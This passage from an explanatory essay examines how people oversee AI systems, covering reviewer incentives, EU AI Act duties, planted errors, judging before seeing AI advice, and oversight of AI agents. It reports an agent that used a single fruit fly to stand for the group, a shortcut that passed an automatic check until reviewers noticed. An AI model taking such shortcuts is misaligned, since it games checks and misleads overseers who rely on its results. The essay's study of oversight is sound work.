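Many current oversight jobs fall between these two examples. The radiologists in Huang and colleagues' study edited a draft for every X-ray, easy or hard, so the AI saved them some writing but didn't reduce the number of cases they handled. Adler and Borys describe a group of researchers who think machines have no general effect on skill, because managers have so much freedom in how they use the machines. That view seems at least partly right for AI, since a hospital could use the same X-ray software to support either an expert job or a clerical one.

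### Paying someone to keep checking

Skilled overseers also need an incentive to make the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, argue that employers will find this incentive harder to provide as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people who review outputs that are almost always correct must work hard for very little result, and paying them enough to do it consistently becomes increasingly expensive.

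The bonus needed to get a reviewer to check an AI's work can grow quickly as errors become rarer. Suppose that an AI drafts reports, and that a careful check finds every error but takes effort the reviewer values at $2. The employer can't see whether the reviewer has checked, so it pays a bonus for each correct final report. If 1 draft in 10 is wrong, checking raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. If 1 draft in 1,000 is wrong, the bonus must be at least $2,000, and the employer will owe it on every correct report, including the 999 in every 1,000 that needed no correction.

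Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a general version of this argument. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Under any rule that depends only on accuracy, including a bonus for a nearly perfect record, the payment must still grow without limit as errors become rarer, although the minimum they prove for this case grows much more slowly.

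When the error rate falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the minimum for proportional pay rises a hundredfold, while the general minimum only triples for someone indifferent to risk. Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because nearly all the reports the employer inspects would have been correct without any effort from the reviewer.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers to catch them. In the example above, the employer could put an error in 1 draft in 20 and pay $40 for each one the reviewer corrects. Checking then earns the reviewer an average of $2 per draft, however reliable the AI is. They tested their approach in simulations that assumed how burdensome people find effort and how they respond to pay, so we don't yet know whether real reviewers would behave this way.

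The contracting argument is about effort, so it doesn't show that reliable AI makes oversight more skilled. A novice and an expert would both need a reason to look, and high pay for looking would compensate them for tedium. Still, the cost may affect whether anyone gets paid for the skill. Knowledge at Wharton says a rational employer might instead delay using the AI, rely on it alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

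The proofs also leave out some reasons people work carefully. They assume that people weigh effort only against money and that pay can't fall below zero, which excludes fines and lawsuits. A radiologist who fears being sued over a missed cancer has a strong reason to look, even without a bonus for every correct report. Knowledge at Wharton's article asserts that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. But the English mammogram readers, who weren't checking an AI, stayed about as good at recognising cancers even though they rarely saw one.

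*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. According to its analysis, the best policy was to let the AI decide the confident cases alone and give people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's predictions as well added almost nothing.

Under this policy, the overseer's job would be expert work, like that of the radiologist who reads only doubtful X-rays, but nobody would catch the AI's confident mistakes. An employer might accept that in fact-checking, but in high-risk work the law may require the employer to keep a person in charge.

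### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that develops a high-risk system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

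Article 26(2), as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. The provision clearly recognises that overseers need skill, and that skill is not enough without authority, as the case of England's exam algorithm showed.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act, postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

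Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The date for AI built into regulated products, which should include most diagnostic software, is 2 August 2028.

The Act's competence requirement will take effect even later for some overseers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems on the market before the new date must comply only if someone substantially modifies them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified. A benefits agency could therefore use an existing system for more than three years before the Act required its overseers to be competent.

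Other overseers fall outside these rules. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts some groups of regulated products, aircraft among them, from most of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26. Pilots therefore remain under aviation law. A developer who reviews a coding agent's changes to an ordinary website isn't covered either, because the agent isn't a high-risk system.

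### A duty to teach, with no level to reach

Article 4, which covers all AI systems and not just high-risk ones, has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy*. Providers and deployers originally had to do their best to ensure that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Under the amended version, they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level in any individual.

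Cuatrecasas reports that the European Commission had proposed removing the duty and instead having the Commission and national governments encourage AI literacy. The European Parliament insisted on keeping a duty for organisations, in the softer form that became law. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

Even under the old wording, an employer could have trouble proving that its staff had reached a "sufficient" level. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, written before the amendment, said that Article 4 did not oblige employers to measure what their employees knew about AI. The amendment still weakened the standard, because an authority could previously have argued that a workforce with no understanding of its software fell short of "sufficient", whereas the employer can now answer that it offered a course.

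AI literacy is also only a small part of what an overseer needs. The Act defines it as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This definition doesn't require expertise in the work being overseen, so a hospital administrator could meet it without being able to read an X-ray.

### Could an overseer fail the legal test?

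Article 26(2) is stricter than Article 4 because it requires overseers to have the necessary competence. The new sentence about not guaranteeing a level of AI literacy applies only to the literacy duty, so it shouldn't weaken this requirement. Neither Cuatrecasas nor Orrick lists a change to the rule on overseers among the amendment's main effects.

But the article doesn't specify what competence is necessary, or how and how often to measure it. Other parts of Article 26 are much more precise. For example, deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, which an inspector can easily check. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

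An inspector could still identify extreme failures, such as a hospital having a receptionist approve X-ray reports, which would plainly be a breach once the rule applied. Authority is also fairly easy to test, because an inspector can check whether the overseer is able to stop the system. It is much harder to say whether the law would accept one of the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, who usually chose the wrong category when the AI did. That radiologist has the qualifications and training, and the Act sets no minimum score for catching errors.

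Aviation law requires pilots to be tested on manual flying. The FAA concedes that these tests are imperfect, but a pilot who fails one learns of the problem before an accident.

A comparable rule for overseers of AI could require them to catch a stated share of the errors in a sample of outputs. It would also have to limit how many correct outputs they could reject, so that nobody could pass by rejecting everything.

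## Can training and job design keep overseers able to catch errors?

If a law required overseers to catch a stated share of errors, employers would need a way to get them to that level. The right remedy depends on why overseers miss errors. A radiologist needs practice if they can no longer recognise a subtle fracture, or a reason to look closely if they have stopped doing so.

### Practising without the machine

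Bainbridge first suggested that operators who were losing task skill control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers found that laughable, she wrote, they would have to provide simulator practice instead. Some operators seem to have wanted the practice. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

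Airlines can use both methods. The FAA encourages pilots to fly entire departures or arrivals by hand, at least periodically, and to practise with different combinations of automatic aids switched off. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation regulator, more cautiously advises airlines to consider weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience before allowing manual flying, and to check flight data for any loss of precision.

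Both documents are guidance, and airlines' policies differ widely. According to EASA, some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory for the Americas, cites data from three large airlines whose pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average.

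The evidence that such policies work is indirect. Recent practice predicted how accurately airline pilots flew by hand, but the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had more trouble with navigation and diagnosis than with the controls. A pilot who steers by hand along a route the computer has worked out gets little practice at navigation or diagnosis. To keep up their navigation skills, pilots would have to do some of the navigating themselves, for instance by working out the aircraft's position before looking at the map.

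Simulators let pilots practise failures that would be too dangerous to practise in flight. Bainbridge thought a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that teaching fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than a set response to each failure. Casner and colleagues' doubts about airline refresher training are consistent with this view.

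Hospitals have less evidence to guide them. Tanner reports that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" and asked which skills clinicians need to retain. Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The endoscopists in Poland and Japan already did so, and their unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. Neither study varied the amount of unaided work, so neither shows how much is enough.

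Radiologists could also practise on stored X-rays for which the hospital already knows the diagnosis. They would get immediate feedback, and no patient would have to go without the AI. Similar practice with stored images would help an endoscopist recognise polyps but not steer the camera.

### Planting errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare, and practice doesn't solve this problem. Airports try to solve it by making targets more common. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners get frequent feedback on whether they caught these planted threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who catch too few to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

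At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88 percent of the planted threats. They might not do as well with real threats, because some of the planted ones looked fake. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images, and by their ratings about 34 percent of the airport's planted threats were badly inserted or in an implausible place, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 percent for loose items in trays and 8 percent for bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that planting threats still serves its purpose, but they didn't measure whether it helps screeners find real ones.

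The signal detection model shows why planting errors might help an overseer catch real ones. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an overseer with a d′ of 2 catches almost none of the errors when only 10 in 10,000 drafts are wrong. If the employer plants another 990 realistic errors, so that a tenth of the drafts are wrong, the best criterion for flagging a draft falls. The overseer then catches an average of 4.6 of the 10 real errors but also raises about 161 false alarms.

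The overseer in this example is more willing to flag drafts but no better at telling good ones from bad. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the same trade-off in baggage screening. At an airport, each flagged bag typically requires a manual search and a test for traces of explosives, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*.

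Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

A hospital that planted wrong diagnoses in AI drafts would make the AI look less reliable than it is. Airports largely avoid this problem because a planted gun isn't a mistake by the X-ray machine. The planted errors are meant to make radiologists somewhat more suspicious, but too much suspicion would lead them to reject good findings. The hospital could reveal each planted error as soon as the radiologist had finished with the draft, so that radiologists could judge the AI by its real errors. It would also have to remove every planted error they missed before the report reached anyone treating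 the patient.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in the work of AI agents too, and treating a miss as a sign that the overseer needs a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results in performance reviews. Overseers might then concentrate on the kinds of error their employer tends to plant.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

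Automation bias needs a different remedy, because an overseer who has read the AI's answer may find it hard to think of another. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested whether recording one's own answer first helps. In China, 240 trainee teachers read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement.

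One group of trainees answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise, another saw the recommendation from the start, and a third had no AI. Half of the 12 recommendations were misleading. On those, trainees who answered first chose the right plan and reason 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for those who saw the recommendation from the start. When the recommendation was good, the figures were 65.2 and 66.2 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

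Whether judging first is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong, and a useful AI is wrong far less than half the time. If judging first raises accuracy by 16 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 1 point when the AI is right, it lowers overall accuracy once the AI's error rate drops below about 6 percent. The 1-point figure is very uncertain, and the true loss could be zero or several times larger. Still, a remedy that works well against bad advice may do little for the overseers of a reliable system.

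A trial with a more accurate AI gave a less favourable result. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US physicians worked through difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who answered first scored 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after seeing the AI's analysis. The group that saw the analysis first scored 85 percent. The difference between 82 and 85 percent could be chance, but those who saw the analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. GPT-4 alone scored higher on average than either group, so doctors had more to gain from following it than from resisting it. The trial wasn't designed to test whether they caught its errors.

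Everett and colleagues also noticed that the doctors' answers seemed to influence the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers in with the case, and GPT-4's analysis apparently leaned towards those answers despite an instruction to analyse the case independently. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should probably hide the doctor's answer from the AI as well.

Measures that make people think before they accept an AI's answer have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that in single decisions these measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three of them failed in a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which people often found the most effective measures frustrating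 or cumbersome.

Judging first also gives the overseer practice at the task on every case. A radiologist who reads each X-ray before opening the AI's draft should keep her skill much longer, though she loses much of the time the draft would have saved. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* proposes this order for medical trainees, who might otherwise never acquire the skill, but presents it as a concept that still needs testing.

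The method is harder to use with a coding agent, because a programmer who writes the program first doesn't need the agent. The programmer could instead write down what the program must do before looking at the agent's code. Someone who had listed "a refund cancels a charge" would have had a better chance of finding one of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

### Making the work less passive

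Some overseers respond to passive work by redoing the AI's work themselves. In workshops reported in October 2025, Faas and colleagues asked 12 experienced graders, in four groups of three, to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. Most began by marking every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had made them fall back on their old grading habits.

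On reflection, the graders preferred to check only some tests, such as those with zero or full marks and those where a harsh mark would make a student fail. Two groups designed an interface without a button to accept each mark, so that graders wouldn't feel obliged to consider every mark. Checking only some tests would make the job quicker and more interesting, but it only works if graders can guess where the errors are. Marking every test again is tedious, but it keeps graders in practice and can reveal errors in unexpected places. The workshops didn't measure which approach caught more errors.

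The three-month study of university tutors, which Faas and colleagues published in October 2026, tested interface changes in a real job. The eight tutors, whose AI assistant served 159 students, described the work as repetitive and, more importantly, couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
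- a way to save conversations for later
- comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a page for sharing interesting cases with other tutors
- messages to students
- a revision of the AI's instructions based on the tutors' feedback

Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter, and several liked sharing cases. Afterwards, all but one rated their sense of mastery higher. But they still doubted that their work had much effect, perhaps because the researchers had used their feedback to change the AI only once. All but one also rated the work either as sociable as before or less sociable.

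The study had no comparison group and didn't count the errors that tutors caught, so it shows only that interface changes can make oversight somewhat more satisfying. The filter could even make oversight worse, because tutors used it to find the most stimulating conversations, and the AI may err in dull ones.

### Proposals for overseers of AI agents

Researchers have proposed more ways to help people catch AI agents' errors than they have tested. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that empirical research is only beginning to explore how people oversee AI in real settings. In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues published an inventory of possible measures. Some of these, including planted errors, rest breaks and having overseers make their own judgment before seeing the AI's, have been tested in other kinds of work. Rest breaks restored the performance of Mackworth's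 observers.

Other items in the inventory are reasonable but still need testing with agents. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, instead of interrupting the overseer at every step. Employers could stop rewarding overseers for how much they approve, and make sure the person checking an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for overseers who approve as much as before but spend less time on each review. Relying on review times alone could lead managers to retrain people who don't need it. The English mammogram readers sped up during a session without getting noticeably worse at recognising cancers.

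In July 2026 the research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that overseers can't intervene usefully unless they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. Seeing what it is doing can be difficult. In one example, a team of five AI agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east.

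Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. The result passed the automatic check because that fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work, and they needed to know their field's methods to see why it was wrong.

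That knowledge also made some checks quick. In another task, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks. If the plot didn't show this, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot could still look plausible if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame.

Passi and Singh want developers to let users click on part of an output and see the steps behind it. They want employers to make sure overseers have the time, training, authority and expertise they need, and to secure access to an agent's records before adopting the agent. Passi and Singh observed the obstacles these changes address, but they haven't tested whether the changes would help overseers catch more errors.

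### Leaving the watching to software

Many of these remedies try to keep people alert, but staying alert may be the wrong job to give them. Bainbridge wanted alarms to do the monitoring, with "alarms on alarms" if necessary, but added that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse the operator. Mitchell and colleagues likewise suggest automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, and limits on what an agent may do without approval. Software that blocks an agent from deleting files, for example, works even when nobody is paying attention.

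Alarms reduce the need for vigilance much more than the need for expertise. People still have to decide what should trigger an alarm and work out what it means when it sounds, and they remain responsible for errors that no alarm covers. The collapsed-lung alert in Huang and colleagues' study missed some cases, which a radiologist could find only by reading the X-rays.

Automatic shutdown goes further, because nobody has to take over in a hurry. Where stopping is safe, the person no longer needs fast reactions or a detailed picture of what the system was doing just before it stopped. They still have to find out why it stopped and decide whether to restart it, but they may have hours to do so.

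The case for software is strongest when people can specify in advance what a failure looks like. If they can't, and a person must follow the system's decisions in detail, Bainbridge thought the computer should use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

### Comparing the costs

These remedies burden different people. The rough figures below combine results from different settings with some invented workloads, so they show the kind of burden and how large it might be.

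| Remedy | Example | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided work with patients | 1 colonoscopy in 10 without AI | Doctors find adenomas in 8 fewer patients per 1,000 |
| Practice on stored cases or a simulator | 4 hours a month | 2.5% of a full-time doctor's working hours |
| Planted errors | 99 planted in every 1,000 drafts | 16 false alarms per 1,000 drafts, plus time spent on the planted errors |
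| Judging first | 57 extra seconds per case | 16 hours per 1,000 cases |

The first row uses the difference of about 8 percentage points in detection rates with and without the software at the Japanese hospital. The third row uses the model of an overseer with a d′ of 2. The last row uses the average time difference in Everett and colleagues' trial, which could be due to chance.

Unaided work is the only one of the four that directly deprives patients of the AI's help, and a hospital would struggle to justify it as a precaution against software failure. Suppose the software is unavailable for 1 colonoscopy in 100, and doctors who never practise without it find adenomas in 6 percentage points fewer patients when it is off, which is about the size of the fall in Poland. The lost skill would affect 0.6 patients per 1,000, compared with 8 per 1,000 affected by the practice meant to prevent it.

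Unaided work could still be worthwhile if it helped doctors catch what the software misses in routine use. None of the colonoscopy studies measured that benefit. Until a study does, a hospital has good reason to try practice on stored cases first, and to reserve unaided work with patients for skills that doctors can't practise any other way.
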